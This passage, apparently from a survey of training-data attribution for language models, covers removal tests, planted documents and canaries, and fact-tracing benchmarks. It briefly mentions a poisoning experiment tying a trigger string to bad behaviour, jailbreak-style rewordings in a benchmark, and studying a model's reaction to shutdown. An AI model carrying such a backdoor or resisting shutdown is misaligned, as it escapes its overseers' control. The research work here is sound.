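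Removing random documents and filling the gap by the same rule controls for the amount of text and repetition, but not for the kind of text added. If a method deletes mostly code and the fresh text is mostly news, the retrained model has seen less code and more news, and a fall in its programming ability could come from either change. Drawing the replacement text from the same sources as the deleted documents reduces this problem, but it also narrows the question to whether those documents mattered more than others of their kind.

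Masking gradients, as Chen, Luo and Pan did, avoids replacement text and keeps every other document in its original place in the training order, but some batches then contribute fewer gradients than others. Random masking had a negligible effect in their experiment, so the smaller batches were probably harmless there. In another test, they replaced high-ranked sequences from one stretch of training with high-ranked or random sequences from other stretches. The high-ranked replacements did better than the random ones, whichever stretch they came from. This is good evidence that the scores picked out a kind of text, and it shows that no particular sequence in the original stretch was essential.

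### Judging attribution by its usefulness

Developers already delete and reweight training data to get better models, so one could judge attribution by whether it helps them do this. Matlin and colleagues take this position, arguing that attribution should steer pretraining by finding properties of data that explain a gain, such as a type of structure or content, which developers can then turn into a rule for selecting text. Unlike a ranking, which is useful for the run that produced it, such a rule can be tried on a new corpus without computing influence again.

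Matlin and colleagues propose comparing the rule derived from attribution with selectors that need less compute, such as filtering by perplexity, using a trained classifier, or adjusting the mixture of sources. The comparison would use a held-out corpus and give each method the same total compute. That total includes the compute used to discover the rule, so the other methods could use the same amount to train on extra text or try more mixtures. Matlin and colleagues state that their position fails if the rules from attribution don't win, but they have not run this comparison.

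The test is much harder to pass when it includes the compute used for discovery. Coalson and colleagues report that scoring a billion tokens with a Llama model of about a billion parameters took 145 hours on one H100 GPU. By the rule of thumb, training that model on the same tokens for four epochs takes about 20 hours. Using the 160-million-parameter Pythia model instead, with other speed-ups, cut the scoring to 7.5 hours, still more than the 2.7 hours the rule of thumb gives for training the small model. Matlin and colleagues single out this work as a case where nobody yet knows whether the discovered rule would carry over to another corpus, or do better than a low-compute toxicity classifier once the classifier is given the same amount of compute.

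Usefulness is an imperfect standard because a method can choose good data for the wrong reasons. In their list of the evidence that different claims require, Matlin and colleagues accept that a controlled change to the data can show that the change helps, but not that the explanation behind it was right. For example, a rule that prefers long, well-punctuated documents might improve a model even if attribution had credited the wrong documents and the rule had matched them by accident.

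In the induction-head experiments, the more useful data does not seem to have come from more accurate attribution. Chen, Luo and Pan took the 2,000 highest-ranked sequences for their 14-million-parameter model, had a language model describe the patterns in them, and generated new text from those patterns. Adding this text to the training data of the 160-million-parameter model raised the score of its induction heads by 9.8%. Text generated in the same way from the larger model's own rankings raised it by only 2.6%. If usefulness measured accuracy, the small model's rankings would show what influenced the large model better than the large model's own rankings do, which is hard to believe. The researchers' explanation is that similar patterns teach the skill at both sizes, and the small model's patterns may have been easier to turn into good synthetic text.

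Accurate attribution can also fail to be useful, because a document's past contribution is a weak guide to its future value. This is a reason for a developer to drop the method, but not for an investigator who wants to know where a deployed model's behaviour came from, because the investigator is trying to find the past contribution.

A failed race is also hard to interpret, because the property that seemed to explain the gain may not matter, or the influence estimates that suggested it may have been wrong. Matlin and colleagues propose retraining small models to find out which is true. If deleting the high-ranked documents changes a small model as predicted, the estimates were probably sound for that model, and the problem is the rule derived from them. If it doesn't, the race wasn't a fair test of the rule.

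## Planting documents in a pretraining run

An experimenter who adds invented documents to the corpus before training knows in advance which documents contain the planted information. Removal tests have no such known answer, because they start from a behaviour and look for the documents behind it. If a model can give the birthplace of a person who exists only in a planted biography, it either learned the birthplace there or guessed. To separate learning from guessing, the experimenter writes twice as many biographies as needed, adds a randomly chosen half to the corpus, and compares the model's answers about the two halves. This takes one training run, because the withheld biographies serve as the control that a leave-one-out comparison would get from a second model.

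Privacy researchers similarly plant texts called canaries, which often contain a random or rare string, to find out how easily a model leaks its training data.

### Two hundred invented people

Suppose the experimenter writes 200 short biographies in 100 matched pairs. The two people in a pair come from towns of similar size, have equally common names and get biographies of equal length. A coin toss decides which biography in each pair enters the corpus. The experimenter then randomly assigns the 100 chosen biographies to appear 1, 4, 16 or 64 times, 25 at each level, and scatters the copies through the training data. At 200 tokens each, the 2,125 copies come to 425,000 tokens, less than a thousandth of a percent of C4.

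After training, the experimenter asks the model for each person's birthplace and records the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the right town. The results in this table are invented.

| Copies | Pairs | Inserted people | Their withheld partners | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | −6.9 | −7.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 25 | −6.3 | −6.9 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 25 | −4.6 | −7.1 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 25 | −1.5 | −7.0 | 5.5 |

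With 64 copies, the typical probability of the right town rises from about 0.1% to 22%. If the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error for 25 pairs is 0.3. The effects of 16 and 64 copies are then clear, the effect of four copies is two standard errors from zero, and the effect of a single copy can't be distinguished from noise. By the formula used earlier for pairs of training runs, 8(σ/δ)², detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 1,800 pairs of biographies, all of which would fit in one run.

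Retraining noise also matters less here. If a run happens to be worse at biographies in general, its answers about both inserted and withheld people get worse, and the difference between them stays the same.

### What the comparison measures

Write Yᵢ(1) for the model's result on person i if that person's biography is in the corpus, and Yᵢ(0) for the result if it isn't. The run reveals only one of these numbers for each person, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate the average effect:

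average effect = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)], over all n people

The average result for inserted people minus the average for withheld people is an unbiased estimate of this quantity. Each invented person is an experimental unit, so one run provides a hundred treated units, whereas in expected leave-one-out retraining each run is a single unit. A run with another seed might give a somewhat different average, so measuring how a training recipe behaves in general still takes a few runs.

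The estimate also assumes that the documents do not interact, so that the result for one person depends only on whether that person's own biography was included. If the model also learns from the planted biographies how biographies usually go, its answers about withheld people will improve too, and the comparison will capture only what it learned about each person from that person's own biography. A second model, trained with no planted documents, would measure the rest. If its average for the same withheld people were −7.5 instead of −7.0, the planted biographies as a group would have raised the average by 0.5 for people they never mention.

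### Scoring an attribution method

The experimenter can use the same run to score an attribution method. For each inserted person, the query is the sentence that gives the birthplace, and the method should rank copies of that person's biography near the top of the corpus. This test is fair for people with 16 or 64 copies. A single copy had almost no effect on average, so a method that ranks some page about the town above it may be right.

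Word search passes this test easily, because each invented name occurs nowhere else. Two other tests are harder. The first uses queries about withheld people. The other people's biographies had little or no effect on these queries, so a method that gives them high scores is responding to the format of a biography. The second test is to add up the scores of all copies of a biography, convert the sum into a predicted rise in log-probability, and average the predictions over the 25 people at each level. The averages should be close to 0.1, 0.6, 2.5 and 5.5. BM25 doesn't predict the size of an effect, so only this last test measures what a causal method adds.

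Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested attribution methods against known causes by withholding natural text instead of planting their own. They trained one model on a whole corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a certain property. One property was the use of reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" against the ungrammatical "The boy hurt herself". They kept the queries where the full model preferred the correct sentence and the other model did not. Then they checked whether TrackStar, plain gradient similarity and a version of EK-FAC ranked the withheld sentences high for those queries. The models were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

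On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant to the query, but many did not contain the property, and the results varied with the property, the model's size and the method. Some queries probably passed the selection by chance. Each query had one wrong alternative, so two models guessing at random would pass it a quarter of the time. Sindlinger and colleagues call their criterion loose, and report that other definitions of learning led to the same conclusions.

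They also rank each document by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. This would suit planted biographies too, because subtracting a biography's influence on a wrong birthplace from its influence on the right one removes whatever it contributes to sentences about birthplaces in general.

### Ten experiments in one run

Planting documents is only worthwhile if the model stays close to an ordinary one. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) tested this by running ten unrelated experiments at once. The researchers retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open-recipe model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. Apart from the experimental changes, they used the same initial parameters and the same batches in the same order as the original run, so the original model serves as a control. The changes affected 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the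 data.

| Experiment | Change to the data | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Paraphrases of four texts about fictional entities | 26 million | Model answers 25% of questions about them |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 500,000 synthetic school problems | 180 million | 40% accuracy on six-step problems, against 5% for the control |
| Test contamination | Answers to benchmark questions, 4 to 144 copies each | 106 million | Gain of about 1 point at 4 copies, 19 points at 144 |
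| Canaries | Chats that end in odd tokens | 246 million | Rare tokens leak most |
| Verbatim completion | Removal of 1,000 passages that the control can recite | 1.1 billion | Model still completes 74.4% of them |
| Watermarks | Random noise added to the model's numerical input for some texts | 210 million | Noise detectable after training |
| Poisoning | Texts that tie a trigger string to bad behaviour | 235 million | Trigger makes the model repeat its prompt or write gibberish |
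| Forgetting | Replacement of whole batches | 19 million | Loss on a batch drops at once, then drifts back to the control's level |
| News articles | Articles from a benchmark for removing knowledge | 152 million | None reported |
| Random replacement | Other text from the same source | 1.5 billion | None reported |

On 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, the model with the experiments scored 55.15% and the control 55.51%, a difference of 36 questions. Their losses on ordinary held-out text were 2.6100 and 2.6088, respectively. Training took 15 days on eight GPUs, which is 2,880 GPU-hours, or about $5,800 at the price used in the earlier estimates. Ten separate runs would have cost ten times as much. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate runs or fine-tuning, and all five reproduced the earlier findings.

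Bordt and Pawelczyk's contamination experiment is the closest to the example of the invented people. They withheld 10,000 benchmark questions, inserted others 4 times (8,000 questions), 12 times (5,000), 36 times (2,000) or 144 times (2,000), and compared the model's accuracy on each group. In a variant, they inserted questions only during an early stretch of training. At the end of training, the effect was still significant for the questions with the most copies and those with the fewest, but not for those in between. Repetition alone would not produce this pattern, and they suspect that the groups differed in difficulty from the start. Matching questions by difficulty before the random draw guards against this. The control model can reveal such a difference, because its accuracy should be the same on every group.

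In the verbatim experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk collected passages that the original model could complete word for word from a 25-token prompt, many of them software licences and other boilerplate, and removed every exact occurrence of 1,000 of them from the training data. The new model still recited about three-quarters of those 1,000. A model's ability to recite a passage is therefore poor evidence that it learned the passage from an exact copy, since it can learn the same words from near copies. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not test any attribution method, but they published the model and the changes to its data, so others could test one.

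### How many copies leave a mark

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a family of models for this kind of comparison. They planted book passages, biographies, chats and benchmark questions, and randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. The planted copies total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of a 100-billion-token corpus. To keep the copy counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 documents that matched a planted text. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with and without the planted texts.

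The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen withheld one, so 0.5 means insertion made no difference.

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
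| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy of a planted text has almost no detectable effect in a corpus of this size, even when averaged over many texts. An attribution test on texts planted once would therefore have hardly any effect to trace, although most real documents also appear only once. The same planted texts had a weaker effect in the larger corpus than in the smaller one on nearly every task, so an experiment on a larger corpus needs more copies to get an effect of the same size.

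The text of a planted document matters as much as the number of copies. In their canary experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk split a collection of chats into 29 groups of 4,000 and withheld another 34,907. They appended 1, 8 or 32 tokens to the chats in most groups and included each chat in the training data 1, 4 or 16 times. The added tokens were rare tokens, tokens to which the original model assigned the lowest probability at that point, or random tokens. Rare tokens leaked most, followed by low-probability tokens and then random ones. Raising the number of copies from one to 16 doubled the measured leakage for rare tokens, while the other kinds were hard to detect below 16 copies.

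Bordt and Pawelczyk also compared methods on texts that occurred only once. Noise watermarks were the easiest to detect, followed by rare tokens, while an ordinary chat with no canary left no measurable trace. To detect a watermark, the experimenters check whether the gradient of the model's loss on a text points in the direction of the noise they added to that text during training. This works because they know exactly what signal to look for, whereas an attribution method has to find an effect that nobody has marked.

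### Whether planted documents affect one another

Bordt and Pawelczyk's design requires each experiment's outcome to have the same distribution whichever other experiments are present. To check this before the full run, they took the original model's checkpoint after 210 billion tokens and trained it for 100 more steps, replacing about 1% of the data with data from one experiment. Then they measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment and got a table with the planted data in the rows and the outcomes in the columns. A change off the diagonal indicates an interaction between experiments. In a final short run, they included data from all the experiments at once.

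The researchers first checked whether the test could find an interaction by running it on ten benchmarks that probably overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder questions of ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant interactions among the experiments themselves.

That result rules out large interactions better than small ones. Bordt and Pawelczyk measured how much each outcome fluctuates over 2,000 steps of normal training, and counted a change as real only if it fell outside an interval twice as wide as the full range of those fluctuations. A modest interaction could therefore go undetected. A hundred steps may also be too few for slow interactions to develop. The test can't be applied to the verbatim experiment, because withholding passages for 100 steps does nothing to a model that has already memorised them.

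Wei and colleagues used full training runs to check whether the different kinds of planted text interacted. They trained three smaller models, one with only the book passages and paraphrases planted, one with only the biographies and chats, and one with only the benchmark questions. On its own kind of text, each behaved like the model with all the planted texts.

Comparing inserted with withheld items is valid only if inserting one item doesn't affect the model's performance on the withheld ones. Hubble reports a case where it does. WinoGrande is a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in a word or two, which reverses the right answer. The models did worse on questions whose partner they had seen in training than on entirely new questions. Inserting one sentence of a pair and withholding the other would therefore overstate the effect of insertion, because it lowers performance on the withheld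 sentence. Matched documents should be similar in difficulty but not in wording. If their wording is similar, the experimenter should insert or withhold them together.

The number of copies of other items can matter too. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned language models on rewriting emails, some of which contained a secret four-digit code. They measured how highly the model ranked the true code among the 10,000 possible ones:

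exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank of the true code)

The maximum exposure is about 13.3, and a code ranked in the middle scores 1. Codes that appeared twice had exposure well above the baseline when the training data also held codes with up to 64 appearances. When every code appeared exactly twice, exposure fell back to the baseline. The two designs also differed in the total number of canary emails, and the high-copy emails may have taught the model to memorize such codes.

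If pretraining behaves the same way, the biographies with 64 copies cause part of the effect that the invented-people table shows for four copies. The experimenter could test this by training a second model in which no biography has more than four copies. Schwarzschild and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, where planted examples make up a far larger share of the data, so the interaction may be weaker in a pretraining run.

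### When in training the text appears

Wei and colleagues also trained six models with the planted texts included during only one part of training. When the texts came in the first quarter, the finished model did not retain them. When they came in the last quarter, it retained more of them than a model trained with the texts spread over the whole run.

Hubble's results show that identical copies of a text have very different effects depending on whether they appear at the start or the end of training, which makes them a test for attribution methods. An influence function computed on the finished model gives the copies identical scores, because its formula uses only the text and the final parameters. A method such as SOURCE, which treats stretches of training separately, can in principle capture the difference.

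Ordinary training already assigns documents to different times at random, because developers shuffle the corpus. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used this to measure memorisation in existing Pythia models without planting or retraining anything. They defined memorisation as the effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that same text. For a group of texts that the model saw at step g, the estimate at a later checkpoint c is

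memorisation = (group's score at c − group's score just before g) − (same change for held-out texts)

where the score is the average log-probability of a text. Suppose a group's average rises from −5,000 to −4,900, while the average for held-out texts rises from −5,050 to −4,970 over the same period. The model improved by 80 on text it never saw, so only 20 of the group's 100 points count as memorisation. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the group would have improved as much as the held-out texts if the model had never trained on it. That is a weaker assumption than requiring the two to be equally hard to predict, and it can hold even when a developer has removed duplicates from the training text but not from the held-out text.

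Lesci and colleagues applied it to 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, measured at 96 checkpoints. Texts left the strongest immediate mark early in training, when the learning rate was high. Much of this then faded, and by the end of the first pass through the corpus the most recent texts were the best remembered. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models, had concluded that the order of training has little effect on memorisation, but it counted passages that a model could recite exactly. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the different measure and statistical approach explain the disagreement. Hubble supports this explanation, since in one comparison loss showed the effect of four copies of a passage, while exact recital showed no effect with fewer than 16 copies.

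The method gives an average for each stretch of training data, not a figure for each document. It also measures only how training on a text affects the model's predictions of that same text. An experimenter could still use the averages to check the scores an attribution method gives when a document is its own query. Lesci and colleagues discuss influence functions as another way to estimate memorisation but do not test them. Wei and colleagues mention attribution only as a tool that future work on memorisation may need.

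### Canaries and ordinary influence

A canary is easy to memorise and trace because nothing else in the corpus resembles it. Many of the behaviours that investigators want to explain have more diffuse sources. A model's reaction to a threat of shutdown, for example, may draw on thousands of passages, none of which has much effect alone. An attribution method could therefore find every canary and still be useless for explaining such behaviours.

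Even among canaries, the measured effect depends on details that have no obvious counterpart in real documents. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that when the secret code was in the text the model was given to rewrite, the model learned to copy it and could not recall it later, even after many repetitions. When they blanked out the code in the input, so that the model had to produce it from the rest of the email, the model memorized it after a few repetitions. A privacy audit that used only one kind of example would badly misjudge how well the model remembers the other, even though both contain the same secret.

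Planting facts instead of strings answers part of the objection. Bordt and Pawelczyk took four texts about entities such as a fictional government of Mars and had a language model write 10,000 paraphrases of each. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability that the model being trained gave to the correct answers to questions about the texts. It then adjusted the number of paraphrases in the next stretch of training to keep that probability close to a rising target. The finished model gave the answers an average probability of 0.05, against a target of 0.08. The influence is spread over thousands of documents with different wording, so an attribution method would have to credit the whole set.

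In Hubble, Wei and colleagues replaced the exact copies of biographies with paraphrases in the training data of two further models. At high copy counts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases recalled details better than the one trained on exact copies when given only a person's name. Planted text can thus teach a model something closer to ordinary knowledge than a memorised string. However, models trained on paraphrased benchmark questions still failed to answer the original ones.

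The planted facts are easier to trace than most real ones. An invented government has a name that occurs nowhere else, so a word search would find its paraphrases. Each of the four texts also took up about 6.5 million tokens of training data. Competing sources make tracing harder. When Yu and colleagues varied one property of a corpus at a time, redundant and distracting documents lowered attribution accuracy. Bordt and Pawelczyk's arithmetic problems are closer to a case of diffuse influence, because the model learned a skill from 500,000 of them and applied it to new problems, including some slightly longer than any it had seen. But only the set as a whole is a known cause of that skill.

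Random assignment also needs many comparable items, so it does not work for a general disposition, which is a single item. To study the refusal that Grosse and colleagues traced to the story of Hal, an experimenter could write stories about 200 ships' computers, insert a random half, and ask the model how each computer reacts to being switched off. That would measure whether the model had learned the plots. If the stories had also changed how the model speaks about its own shutdown, comparing the inserted and withheld halves would not reveal it, because both halves are tested on the same model. Detecting that change would take a second training run without any of the stories, and enough repetitions of both runs to distinguish the effect from retraining noise.

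## Tracing facts whose source documents are known

In fact tracing, you ask a model a factual question and check whether an attribution method ranks the documents that state the answer above the rest of the training data. This requires no retraining, only a list of facts and their sources. The biographies of the 200 invented people would provide such a list, as would encyclopedia sentences labeled with the facts they state. The test assumes that the model learned each fact from the documents that state it. Some benchmarks make this true by design, but it is often false in ordinary training data.

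### Recall and reciprocal rank

Suppose a model answers two questions correctly, and five training documents state each answer. The ranks in this table are invented.

| Question | Ranks of the five sources | Recall@5 | Recall@10 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Ilse Varga born? | 1, 3, 4, 9, 40 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Where did Tomas Reyl die? | 4, 5, 12, 30, 70 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
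| Average | | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.625 |

Recall@N is the share of a question's sources that appear among the method's N highest-ranked documents. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over questions of one divided by the rank of the highest-ranked source. Because MRR ignores every source after the first, a method can get a perfect score on a question with five sources by ranking first the one that resembles the question, even if it misses the other four.

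Papers define these measures differently. Yu and colleagues set N to the number of sources a question has, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Chang and colleagues use "recall@10" for the share of questions with at least one source in the top ten. By that definition, recall@10 in this example would be 1.0 instead of 0.6.

### Word search against gradients

Ekin Akyürek and colleagues published FTRACE-TREX in 2022 as a retrieval benchmark, and the removal tests on 50 facts later drew on it. Yu and colleagues report that in Akyürek's tests, BM25 found the labelled sources more reliably than gradient methods did.

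Chang and colleagues report that those early tests included only about 300 unrelated sentences per question. Their version of TRAK reached an MRR of 0.401 in a setting of that size, but only 0.001 when it had to rank all 19.6 million sentences in the collection. They attribute most of this failure to two details. TRAK computes gradients of the log-odds and converts them back to the ordinary loss with one correction per document instead of one per token, and it does not scale the gradients to equal length. Adding that scaling to a plain gradient comparison raised its MRR from 0.064 to 0.266.

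TrackStar, which includes the scaling, did better than the older gradient methods but worse than text search. The table shows results for Chang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model on about 5,400 facts. Gecko is a neural network that represents texts as vectors, so a search can match meaning as well as words.

| Method | MRR, 19.6 million encyclopedia sentences | Recall@10 | MRR, 365 million C4 passages | Recall@10 |
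|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | 0.687 | 0.845 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | 0.636 | 0.826 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | 0.338 | 0.515 |

The two halves of the table test different things. The model trained on C4, so the encyclopedia sentences were not necessarily in its training data, and ranking them is closer to a search task than to attribution. The C4 passages were its training data but had no labels, so Chang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each passage supported the fact. In a manual check, 13% of the passages it accepted did not support the fact, and 11% of those it rejected did support it.

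Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) repeated the FTRACE test in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution on language models, using 285 facts and 6,708 training examples. They fine-tuned Pythia with 1 billion parameters and Llama with 1 billion and 8 billion. BM25 had a Recall@50 of 0.78 to 0.87, while the best gradient method for each model had 0.17 to 0.26. Jiao and colleagues blame the test, because a sentence that states a fact usually repeats the names in the question, which makes it easy for a word search like BM25 to find.

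### Breaking the overlap in wording

Jiao and colleagues taught their models false facts to remove that advantage. They took short statements about 20 entities, such as countries, companies and professions, and replaced the right answer with a fixed wrong one in half of the training examples for each entity. One example gave Canada instead of Italy as the country where caciocavallo cheese originated. A model trained on such examples answered that Pietro Ferrero, who died in Italy, had died in Canada, although the question about Ferrero shares almost no words with the example about cheese. The queries are held-out questions to which the model gave the planted wrong answer in all five attempts, and the method has to find the corrupted examples.

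Jiao and colleagues then checked the rankings by deleting the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity, fine-tuning again and measuring how often the model still gave the wrong answers. A lower rate means the method chose examples with more effect.

| Method | Recall@50, Pythia 1B | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Wrong answers left after removal, Pythia 1B | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
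| BM25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 18% | 22% | 27% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 13% | 28% | 20% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 13% | 10% | 1% |
| LESS | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 12% | 15% | 23% |

Gradient cosine compares gradients after scaling them to equal length, and LESS also corrects them using the optimizer's statistics. Both found more of the corrupted examples than BM25 did, and deleting the examples they chose usually removed more of the wrong answers. Jiao and colleagues take this as a sign that recall on their benchmark agrees with the effects of retraining. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it agrees only in part. Gradient cosine and the similarity of internal representations had the same recall, but deleting the examples they chose left 1% of the wrong answers for one method and 20% for the other.

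The retraining experiments have no control run, either with nothing deleted or with random deletions. The original model gave the planted wrong answer to every query, so retraining noise alone would lower the share of wrong answers, as it did with the 50 facts of FTRACE-TREX. The weaker models also have few queries. The size of the training set implies about 275 held-out questions, and Pythia gave the planted answer to only about 25 of them (9%). On that model, LESS and gradient cosine differ by less than one question.

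Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, had three language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and concepts, then continued the pretraining of nine open-weight models on these articles. The benchmark, FakeWiki, also contains "anti-documents", which stay on an article's topic but leave out the facts needed for the answer. A method that only matches topics will rank an anti-document as highly as the real source. Some questions are disguised with rewordings borrowed from jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get around a model's safety training.

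Text search did much worse here than on FTRACE. The strongest search baseline had an average Recall@10 of 35%, and a ranking model that Li and colleagues trained for this task reached 52%. Their model learns from pairs of answers and known sources, with anti-documents as counterexamples. Someone investigating an ordinary model has no such pairs unless documents were planted in its training data. Li and colleagues define the task as finding the document that best supports a response, so even a perfect score would not show what the model would have answered without that document.

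### More sources and look-alikes

BM25 wins on FTRACE but loses on *DATE-LM*. Yu and colleagues point out that nobody can say why, because the benchmarks differ in data, questions and tasks. Their Controlled Attribution Benchmark changes one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of invented facts.

The first kind is a function that always returns the same value. Yu and colleagues added new tokens to the model's vocabulary for the functions and their values, so they could not have appeared in its pretraining data. A language model wrote documents of about 140 words on each function, in styles such as a tutorial, a test file or a cheat sheet. The queries use the template "The output of … is", which never occurs in these documents.

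The second kind is a rule for sorting objects. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to a queue called Birch, and any other suitcase goes to Cedar. The query might call the suitcase a "valise", a word that never appears in the training documents, and give it a combination of properties that never appears there either.

For the functions, Yu and colleagues also built a version with one distractor for every real document. Each distractor is a one-line document that copies the query template exactly and ends in the right value, but concerns a different function.

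The table gives Recall@N for 50 functions, where N is the number of documents about each function. A random ranking would score 0.02 without distractors and 0.01 with them.

| Method | 1 document per function | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, compressed to 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
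| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, with distractors | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| BM25, with distractors | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

With distractors, both versions of TRAK scored 0.01 or less throughout. TRAK multiplies each document's score by one minus the model's average confidence in that document's tokens. The model had nearly memorised the real documents, so their factor was below 0.01, while the distractors' factor was nearly 0.2. This difference was enough to put a distractor first for every query.

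On the sorting rules, no gradient method scored above 0.32. BM25, which could match the words for the properties, scored 1.00. The number of documents per fact mattered more than the number of facts, although EK-FAC's recall at ten documents per function fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of functions rose from 50 to 100.

Recall for the first version of TRAK fell so far partly because that version compressed the gradients too much, as the second version shows. The experiment also changes how often a model sees each document. Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps of ten documents each, so a model with one document per function saw each document 200 times, and a model with 50 saw each only four times. The fall in recall may come from having more sources, from fewer repetitions of each, or from both.

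### How an average hides the answer

A document's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, so most methods in effect score a document by averaging its tokens' scores. Yu and colleagues found that a model learns a fact from only a few of a document's tokens, and that averaging dilutes their scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of a document's 240 tokens are the answer to the query and that each would add 10 to the document's score if the gradient came from the log-odds. Each of the other 235 tokens adds a random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After fine-tuning, the model gives each answer token a probability p of 99%. As the removal tests showed, the ordinary loss multiplies the answer tokens' gradients by 1 − p, so each adds only 0.1. For simplicity, the other tokens add the same amounts under both losses.

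| Loss | Total score, document with the answer | Total score, unrelated document | Average of top ten tokens, document with the answer | Average of top ten tokens, unrelated document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 ± 15 | 0 ± 15 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Log-odds | 50 ± 15 | 0 ± 15 | 6.2 | 2.1 |

With the ordinary loss, neither score distinguishes the two documents. Using the log-odds makes the total usable, but among thousands of candidates some unrelated documents will still score higher than the source by chance. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens removes most of this noise and separates the two documents clearly.

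The real results follow this pattern. With distractors and 50 documents per function, the plain gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to the log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Averaged over all tasks and settings, the two changes together raised the recall of six methods by amounts ranging from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the gradient dot product.

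Averaging also favours short documents. The answer token makes up 1/12 of the average in a distractor of about 12 tokens, but 1/240 in a real document of 240 tokens. With distractors, the log-odds version of the gradient dot product had a recall of 0.05 when it averaged over tokens and 0.85 when it summed over them.

Selecting tokens does not fully fix the problem. On the sorting rules, EK-FAC rose from 0.19 to 0.55, but no other gradient method passed 0.35. TrackStar reached only 0.13 on the functions with distractors, perhaps because scaling gradients to equal length again gives short documents more weight, though Yu and colleagues have not confirmed this. The best number of tokens also depends on the task, since the sorting rules needed more than the functions did. Yu and colleagues could find the best number because they knew the right documents, but they acknowledge that someone studying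 a real model would have nothing to tune it on. The removal tests showed that selecting tokens made little difference on FTRACE-TREX.

### Stating a fact and causing its recall

A method can do badly on recall and still find the documents that affect the model's answers. When Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on FTRACE facts, LESS found 4% of the labelled sources and BM25 found 87%. They then deleted each method's ten highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned again. The model answered 29% of the questions correctly after LESS's deletions and 39% after BM25's. The missing control makes the size of either effect uncertain, but the direction agrees with Yu and colleagues' removal test, where deleting every labelled source lowered the model's score by only 9 points.

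In pretraining, a model has even more ways to learn a fact without reading it. Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's top ten C4 passages for each question by what they contained. For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. For a question about the native language of the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. It doesn't state his language, so it counts as a miss when measuring recall, but a model could easily have guessed Dutch from it. This fits their finding that sentences stating a fact raised the model's confidence less than the passages TrackStar retrieved.

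Recall is even less useful when the model is wrong, because if no document states the error, there is no labelled source to recall. Yet investigators often most want to trace errors. Chang and colleagues' model got 1,592 of the questions wrong, and for 28.5% of these TrackStar found passages that supported the model's answer. Many of those answers were acceptable, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais, whom the answer key lists as a comedian. For the rest of the missed questions, the top passages mostly shared only part of a name with the question or the answer, which suggests that the model was guessing.

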